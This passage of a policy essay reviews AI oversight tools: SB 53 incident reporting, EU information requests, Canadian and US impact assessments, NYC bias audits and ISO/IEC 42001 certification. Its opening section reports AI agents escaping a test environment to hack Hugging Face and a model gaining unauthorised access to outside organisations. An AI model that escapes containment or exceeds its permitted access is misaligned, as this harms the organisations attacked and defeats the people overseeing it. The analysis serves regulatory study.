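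California has no official incident figures yet. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports from January 2027, and these will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A low number could mean that little went wrong, that developers missed or hid incidents, or that the incidents fell below the threshold.

California concluded that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The official count could therefore be zero for a year in which a developer's agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, argues that the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026)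 reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, made this request after the hack.

The most detailed account of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November. Its summary gives no figures on compliance. It calls the law "a critical first step" that generates evidence for later policy, and says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to triage incident information. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these decisions, including the Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic.

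The Carnegie report describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. So far, the law gives the Office of Emergency Services reports to review but no right to inspect a developer's records, which limits its ability to verify those claims. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. A California State Assembly analysis justified the delay on the grounds that auditors needed time to meet the demand. The enacted law omitted the audits, though Illinois has since passed an audit requirement.

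Public documents let outsiders do some checking. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, and might have broken SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is not a legal finding, but public frameworks make this kind of failure easy to detect because anyone can compare what a company promised to publish with what it has published. They are much less useful for detecting errors in a published document. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The subpoena could bring out evidence that the company did not choose to publish.

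The most relevant scoring exercise, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), compared SB 53 itself with a set of AI governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment. It appeared in January, too early to consider how the law worked in practice. Scoring developers' documents against SB 53 would be difficult because the law lists topics without setting a standard for any of them.

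### The European Commission's questions

The EU received more information about the same events, partly because it had the power to demand it. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, even though the incident fell below California's threshold. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* then described the Commission's first use of its new enforcement powers, which was to send leading developers requests about safety, security and copyright.

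In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent information requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the requests as the first real test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the requests went to OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and to Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

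In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It already had an incident reporting system but still had to ask how many incidents there were, which suggests that it did not trust the notifications to be complete, or that the duty to notify didn't cover everything it wanted to know.

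*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

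### Whether to start with disclosure

The case for requiring disclosure first is mainly practical. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so a legal duty adds fairly little cost and mostly makes the documents more consistent. Disclosure rules can also take effect quickly. SB 53 did so about three months after the governor signed it, while the audits in the draft would not have started until 2030. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie report adds that acting too early can entrench bad policies, that acting too late can leave society exposed, and that disclosure produces evidence for better rules later.

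The main objection is that companies choose what to reveal. Stanford Law School's analysis concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, whose supporters include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, make a similar complaint. They argue that the EU's most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

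The events of 2026 mostly support the objection as a criticism of how narrow the duties are, but they don't show that disclosure was the wrong place to start. The Hugging Face hack fell below California's threshold, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email OpenAI sent after its own review found it. Yet OpenAI's disclosures, though late, gave the Australian government and the Commission something to investigate. Self-reports are already useful for gathering information and can show that a company published a required document on time, but they are far too weak to justify approving a release.

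The most obvious improvement would be to require developers to report any unauthorised access by their models to outside systems, even if no one was hurt, and to notify the victim as well as the regulator. Since an initial report needs only four short items, this would take developers little effort. It would also produce a more useful count of incidents than one limited mostly to deaths, injuries and catastrophes.

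## Impact assessments

An impact assessment forecasts what might go wrong with a system, unlike an incident report, which describes something that already has. Canada's federal government has an unusually precise version, which turns the forecast into a score that determines how much scrutiny the system gets.

### From questionnaire to published result

Canada's rules bind federal departments rather than companies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps someone make one, including a tool that only advises a caseworker. The senior official in charge of the programme must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes live.

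The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The project team answers them at the start of the design phase, after talking to the department's lawyers and privacy officials. It answers them again just before launch to check that they describe the system it built. The department then posts the final results on the government's open data portal in English and French, and updates them on a schedule and whenever the system's function changes.

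Suppose a department builds a system that approves or refuses applications for a disability benefit. Its answers to the risk questions might score like this:

| Risk area | Maximum score | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 25 |
| Total | 169 | 96 |

The mitigation questions carry a separate 77 points, for things like audit trails, appeal routes and bias checks on the data. A project that earns at least 80% of those points, which takes 62, gets 15% off its risk score. A project that earns fewer gets nothing off. For the benefits system, a single mitigation point can change the result:

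- with 61 mitigation points, 96 / 169 = 57%, which is Level III
- with 62 mitigation points, (96 × 0.85) / 169 = 48%, which is Level II

The level then sets the department's duties. The main ones, listed below, come from the April 2023 version of the directive, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
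| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

From Level II upwards, the department must also tell applicants in plain language that it uses automation. At Levels III and IV, it must publish documentation about the system and explain each refusal to the person concerned. Staff training gets more demanding at each level.

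So one extra safeguard on paper could decide whether the system may refuse someone a disability benefit with no human involved. Some reward for mitigation makes sense, but granting it only once a team reaches 80% gives a team just below that threshold a strong reason to find one more measure it can claim, and gives no credit to a team that improves from 30% to 70%.

The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they do not know an answer, which seems harder to defend. This is cautious on mitigation questions, because it gives no credit for a safeguard nobody can confirm, but on risk questions it counts an unknown risk as a low one. If the benefits team did not know the answers to questions that should have added 12 points, its score would fall to 84, or just under 50%, and the system would be rated Level II even without mitigation credit.

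Real projects can also score close to a boundary. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage Employment Insurance work show a risk score of 30, which put the project at Level I and meant no expert review and no notice to claimants. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points. If the department used that version, the project scored 24% of the maximum, and three more points would have led to review by an outside expert.

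### The EU, US and Californian versions

The EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A public hospital that used the hiring tool from the first section would need one, but a supermarket chain would not. The organization describes how it will use the system, on whom and for how long, along with the likely harms, the human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong. In similar cases, it may rely on an assessment that the system's vendor has already made.

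Nobody has to carry out these assessments yet, because the EU postponed this duty and others to December 2027. Parliament approved the change on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act*). The Council followed on June 29 (Shumaker, 2026, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Act as adopted in 2024 does not list the assessment duty among those that carry fines of up to 3% of turnover, so penalties depend on national law.

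In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI under memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must describe the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. An agency that has not met the requirements must stop using the system unless it is an exempt limited pilot or has a waiver.

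The Trump administration issued the memorandum in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era one, to which Friedler had contributed. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, find that the new memorandum gives less priority to bias and equity but keeps most of the structure, including the rule that agencies must comply or stop. Agencies had therefore been working towards similar requirements since March 2024, which matters when judging their compliance.

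In California, regulations that took effect in January 2026 require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to assess the risks before they start certain activities, such as selling personal information or using automated technology to make significant decisions about hiring or lending. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when its privacy risks outweigh its benefits, but the business itself decides whether they do.

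| | Who fills it in | Who reads it | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal department | The public and the Secretariat | More duties at higher levels | In force |
| EU | Public bodies and some private users | National authority, with a public summary from public bodies | The authority can follow up, but there is no pass mark | Starts December 2027 |
| US | Federal agency | Internal reviewer and the official who accepts the risk | The agency must stop using a non-compliant system | In force, with a first deadline of April 3, 2026 |
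| California | Business | State privacy agency gets a summary, and the full text on request | The state can penalise a business that fails to do one | In force for new activities, with existing ones due by the end of 2027 |

California's businesses do not have to file their first summaries until April 2028, so the evidence on compliance comes mostly from the US agencies.

### What US agencies have done

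US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's combined file for 2025, lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies labelled 445 high-impact. They reported a finished impact assessment for 37 of these (8%), one in progress for 91 (20%), and nothing for the other 317. Agencies may have done some assessments without reporting them, and some of the 445 uses were not yet in operation. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

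Those inventories came out before the April deadline, and some agencies have improved since. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the high-impact uses, filled in the compliance fields for all 90 that it had deployed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which run many law enforcement systems, had posted no update by then.

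*AI in Action*, an official summary of the previous year's inventory, reported that more than 80% of rights- or safety-impacting uses had a completed assessment as of December 2024. The fall to 8% is too large to take at face value. Friedler told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published more detail about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025, so part of the drop may reflect thinner reporting rather than less work. Both figures also rely on agencies' own reporting, and neither measures the quality of the assessments.

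Outsiders can read the answers in Canada's published results, which they cannot do with the American inventory. But they cannot judge compliance from the number of published assessments without also knowing how many systems should have had one.

No study shows that any of these four designs has reduced wrongful refusals, discrimination or other harm to the people affected. Canadian departments must publish information on how well their systems meet programme objectives, but a system can meet an objective such as faster processing while still wrongly refusing claims. A better test would compare how often appeals overturn decisions before and after a department makes the changes required by its assessment.

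### Avoiding the assessment by changing the label

An agency can meet the US requirement by assessing a system or by deciding that the system is not high-impact. Around the April deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants. These may be reasonable corrections. Brookings' comparison of the 2024 and 2025 inventories is more worrying. Of about 207 uses that appeared in both inventories and that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 32 lost the label a year later, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form the "principal basis" for a decision.

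FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies ruled out a further 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact, many of them for the same reason. Friedler suggested the simpler question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Canada's directive already takes roughly this approach.

The American test may soon exclude most hiring tools used by federal agencies. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's output, that review supplies the justification for the decision. This could hold for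 a short summary of one candidate, but it works much less well for a ranked list, because a recruiter who reads the top 20 of 500 CVs has not reviewed the other 480. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that a tool can heavily influence the outcome and still escape the safeguards.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) shows how an agency may overlook high-impact AI uses when nobody checks its classifications. It had identified no such uses, but in September 2026 its inspector general reported that it had no process for identifying them and had left out of its inventory a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency has since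 accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a better process to identify high-impact uses.

### Can an organisation grade its own work?

The SBA case illustrates the main objection to impact assessments, which is that the organisation that wants to use the system also decides how risky it is. Defenders have three replies of unequal strength.

Publishing an impact assessment lets critics challenge it. If a department rated its system as easily reversible, a benefits lawyer can point out that her clients waited a year for an appeal. But readers can only challenge what the document reveals, and they cannot tell from a score whether the team tested its data for bias. Publication also does not help with systems that the organisation never assessed. Under California's rules, the public may never see the assessment.

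Outside review is a better solution if the reviewer is truly independent. Canada's directive lets a department use an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, a contractor or a government expert. At Level IV, a government expert must come from one of three named federal bodies, such as Statistics Canada. The department must publish the review or a summary of it. However, the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets the department choose its own reviewers, and only projects at Level II or above need one. A team that underrates its system as Level I therefore also avoids the review that might have caught the error. In the US, the reviewer works for the same agency. The SBA's inspector general was more independent than either, because the people running the pilot did not choose who examined it.

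Consultation with affected people could reveal harms that officials would not think of, such as a form that applicants with a particular disability cannot complete. Current designs give it little weight. In Canada's questionnaire, consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 87% of the points and receive the full 15% deduction. M-25-21 requires agencies to let users and the public send feedback where appropriate, which is weaker than requiring agencies to ask for it. Agencies reported an established process for public consultation for only 47 of the 445 high-impact uses.

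### How impact assessments do on the six tests

Canada's assessment passes the defined-method test because its questions, weights and thresholds are all public. The US version only partly passes, because its list of contents is clear but "principal basis" can be interpreted in many ways. All four designs pass the access test, at least for the person filling in the form, who can usually get more information than any outsider about how the organisation will use the system. The exception is a system bought from a vendor that keeps its data and model secret. Canada deals with this by requiring departments to keep the right to test proprietary software and to let outside auditors examine it.

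Impact assessments have not been shown to be reliable, which for a regulator amounts to a fail. An easy test would be to give two teams the same project file and see whether they arrive at the same level. The inventories suggest a problem. The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services labelled 2 of 447. The departments do different work, but both deal with people's health, so that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Impact assessments also fail on independent assessors and on validity, since nobody has shown that a higher score predicts more harm.

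Impact assessments partly meet the test for consequences. The US rule that agencies must comply or stop using an AI system is about as strong as a rule can be. It apparently led some agencies to withdraw systems, but others missed the deadline and kept theirs running.

Regulators can already use impact assessments to gather information, and a regulator that has no list of the AI systems in its sector could reasonably start with them. The assessments can also show that an organisation carried out its duty to assess, provided that someone the organisation did not choose checks a sample of them, including some for systems it labelled low-risk. They are not yet a sound basis for deciding whether a system may be released. For example, a regulator has to look at a benefits system's decisions to find out whether it unfairly refuses disabled applicants.

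## Bias audits of automated decisions

In a bias audit, the auditor normally takes decisions that a system has already made and compares how often it favoured people from different groups. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial hiring software. It passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat the law's central calculation, so its record shows what a regulator can achieve with a defined method alone.

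### What Local Law 144 requires

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion in the city unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The duty falls on the employer, not the vendor, but the vendor of the hiring tool from the first section could commission one audit and share it with its customers. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), lets an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if that employer contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time.

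The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. So the law covers an employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but not one that gives the score and an interview 50% each, even though the score counts for more in the second case.

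New York City's rules exclude any auditor who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a significant financial interest in either. But the rules don't require auditors to have a licence or particular qualification, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors.

The employer then posts a summary on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and what the tool will assess. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

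### The selection rate and the impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the hiring tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 21 of 100 from group B.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
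|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70 |

The auditor does this for each sex, each racial and ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection process may have a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended this. Group B falls below 0.8 and would have needed three more people selected to reach it. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rule is a reason to investigate rather than a verdict. An employer can sometimes justify a low ratio, and a ratio above 0.8 does not rule out a lawsuit.

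Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's rules include an example of a tool that scores "culture fit" and gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer whose tool had that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might break other discrimination laws.

### What the ratio misses

With small samples, the ratio can reflect chance. If the tool really gave groups A and B the same chance of selection, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would still appear about one time in ten. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a gap that large would appear by chance less than one time in a million. The four-fifths rule can also miss a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tool selected 600 of 2,000 people from one group and 255 of 1,000 from another,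 the ratio would be 0.85, which passes the rule, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100. DCWP has not set a standard for statistical significance.

Another example in the city's rules shows how unstable the ratios are for small groups. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, the only one in the example below 0.8. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, as long as the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate. This avoids publishing a nearly meaningless number, but it also gives the smallest groups the least protection from the audit.

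Missing demographic data can matter even more. Suppose 40 more applicants did not state their group, and all of them belonged to group B. If the tool rejected all 40, the true ratio would be 0.50 instead of 0.70. If it selected 21 of them, the ratio would be 1.00. DCWP does not let auditors infer missing race or sex data from other information. When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements.

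The measure for scoring tools compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The audit would report a perfect ratio of 1.00, even though an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

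Combining different jobs can also hide gaps. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of those registered and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of roughly 0.93. But the shortlisting ratio was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time ones. An auditor under Local Law 144 could calculate ratios for shortlisting, but the rules do not require a breakdown by salary or hours.

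The ratio also does not show whether a tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that selected applicants at random would tend to score close to 1.00 in a large sample but be useless to the employer. A typing test for a typist's job might produce a low ratio and still measure a skill the job needs. Telling these cases apart involves comparing the tool's scores with how people later perform, which Local Law 144 does not require. The law also does not cover age or disability. Wright and colleagues note that the first case of algorithmic hiring bias settled by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), in 2023, involved a system that rejected all older applicants.

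### Searching 391 employers for audits

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a longer list, mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They checked what the students found, then emailed the employers to ask about any audits they had missed, and found two more.

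They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study found audits for 18 of the 391 employers, but the other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have used them in ways the law does not cover. Assuming all 18 employers with audits were covered, compliance would have been 90% if the law covered 20 employers in total and 6% if it covered 300. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. *Applied and Filtered* later described all 391 as "covered employers", which the study could not establish.

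The study also has more ordinary limits. Firms that hire Cornell graduates offer mostly professional jobs, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The search took place within about four months of the start of enforcement, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

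The results that employers published look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. In *Auditing Work*, a related study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, auditors said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. I would not treat the published ratios as typical of the tools in use, though this evidence does not prove that employers hide bad results. A larger review, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), covered 116 public audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

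### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, puts the total at two in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint route by calling 311, the city's public helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even a perfect helpline would have produced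 few complaints, because an applicant who gets no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company could account for several of these, but the two reviews still differed too much for an employer to know what would count as compliance. Researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published none, where the worst violations are likely to be.

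The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The claim about evidence is much weaker than the one about resources, because the city had barely looked for evidence. The claim about resources is plausible, since DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* show that its labour office had 13 investigators at the end of 2025 and received 2,494 complaints that year under the worker protection laws it lists.

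DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the complaint route, track annual audits and get more technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Enforcement therefore still depends on complaints, which is its main weakness.

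### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine became DCWP commissioner in January 2026 with a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists hidden fees, subscription traps and delivery workers' pay among the agency's early priorities, but not hiring tools. By November the agency had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale counts algorithmic decision-making among the agency's areas of interest and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

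The city has more capacity to enforce Local Law 144, but there is little sign so far that it has used that capacity. The vendor's blog post describes 2026 as a year of more investigations and real penalties. But in August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said that enforcement could tighten if DCWP acted on the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

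### Why a clear formula was not enough

In a bias audit, getting reliable data and deciding what to examine are harder than applying the formula. The audit company Eticas.ai has written software to run the required tests, but its staff Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and data reliability among the remaining problems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect, or whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two auditors using the same formula may therefore report different ratios because they start with different data.

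The employer also decides whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 said it did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but the answer depends on how much weight recruiters give a tool's score, which nobody outside the company can see. Two employers can therefore use the same tool while only one needs an audit.

Publishing a bad result can cost an employer more than not publishing. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but an employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. If the chance of a fine is close to zero, a cautious lawyer might reasonably advise a client not to post. The law therefore discourages disclosure most when the results are bad, which is when disclosure would be most useful.

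Applicants were supposed to put some of the pressure on employers by avoiding those with biased tools. The students often failed to find the documents, even though they had training and knew what to look for. An applicant who did find one would learn nothing about the human recruiters who might review the application instead, and who could be more biased than the software.

### Would better coverage and enforcement fix it?

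Defenders of bias audits can reply that New York tested a badly drafted law with almost no enforcement, not the idea of bias audits. Those problems do largely explain the missing audits. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and collecting all the reports in one public place. The city could then see which employers owed an audit but had not filed one. It would need to change the scope before raising the risk of fines, because employers could otherwise escape the law by giving the score 50% of the weight instead of 51%.

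Other states are trying different incentives. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but drops the compulsory audit. It gives employers a reason to test for bias by allowing courts to consider their anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. Neither approach has much of a record yet.

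Better enforcement would not fix the weaknesses of the ratio. Even if Local Law 144 were fully enforced, its audits would miss the employer that interviews only the top 20 men, and they would not cover age, disability or fitness for the job. Adding a pass mark of 0.8 could create new problems. In the example with groups A and B, the employer could pass by rejecting eight more people from group A, which would raise the ratio to 0.81 without helping anyone in group B.

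Bias audits are still worth requiring as a source of information if the regulator defines who is covered and receives the reports directly. The regulator could then see which vendors' tools produce low ratios at several employers and investigate those first. An audit can also show that an employer carried out its duty, but only if someone competent rechecks a sample, given how much DCWP missed in its own review. A regulator should not use the impact ratio alone to approve or ban a tool. It would first need to know how often tools that pass go on to discriminate, and Local Law 144 has not produced the data to find out.

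## Certification of management systems

Certification of a management system examines how the organisation behind an AI tool works, whereas a bias audit examines the tool's decisions. The certifier checks who is responsible for risks, what procedures exist and whether staff follow them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the first international standard of this kind for AI. Companies have long used similar standards for quality, the environment and information security, so certifiers already know how to audit management systems.

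### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. To meet it, the vendor of the hiring tool would have to adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess how the tool could harm applicants, choose safeguards, and fix those that do not work. It would list its chosen safeguards in a "statement of applicability", which also defines what the certificate covers.

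ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own targets. It requires a vendor to have a process for managing risks such as bias, but it sets no minimum impact ratio or maximum error rate, and could hardly do so when it is meant for hospitals, banks and chatbot developers alike. Two certified vendors may therefore differ widely on what counts as an acceptable tool.

### From application to certificate

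Certifiers also follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, sets out the requirements of both.

The vendor first proposes a scope, and the certifier must make sure it includes all significant processes and risks. The vendor must declare any records, source code or data that it will not show the auditors. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without them, it must not start until the vendor arranges access.

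In stage 1, which is mainly a document review, the auditors read the vendor's AI policy, risk assessment and other required documents, and decide whether the vendor is ready for the main audit. In stage 2, normally on site, they check whether the vendor follows its policies and whether the management system works in practice. They interview staff, watch people work and inspect a sample of records. The vendor agrees the dates in advance and can object to individual auditors.

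The auditors grade each fault they find as major or minor. A major fault affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Never having run a bias test that the vendor's own policy requires before every release would probably be a major fault, while a single missing signature would probably be minor. Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that the vendor has corrected any major faults, but it only needs to accept a plan for correcting minor ones. If it cannot verify the correction of a major fault within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. The auditors are not allowed to suggest solutions, since they would then be checking their own advice.

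Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate normally lasts three years. If the certifier grants it on June 30, 2027, the first surveillance audit is due by June 30, 2028 and the second in 2029. The vendor then needs a recertification audit before the certificate expires in 2030. Surveillance audits don't have to cover the whole system, but they always cover earlier faults, complaints and changes. The certifier can also visit at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint.

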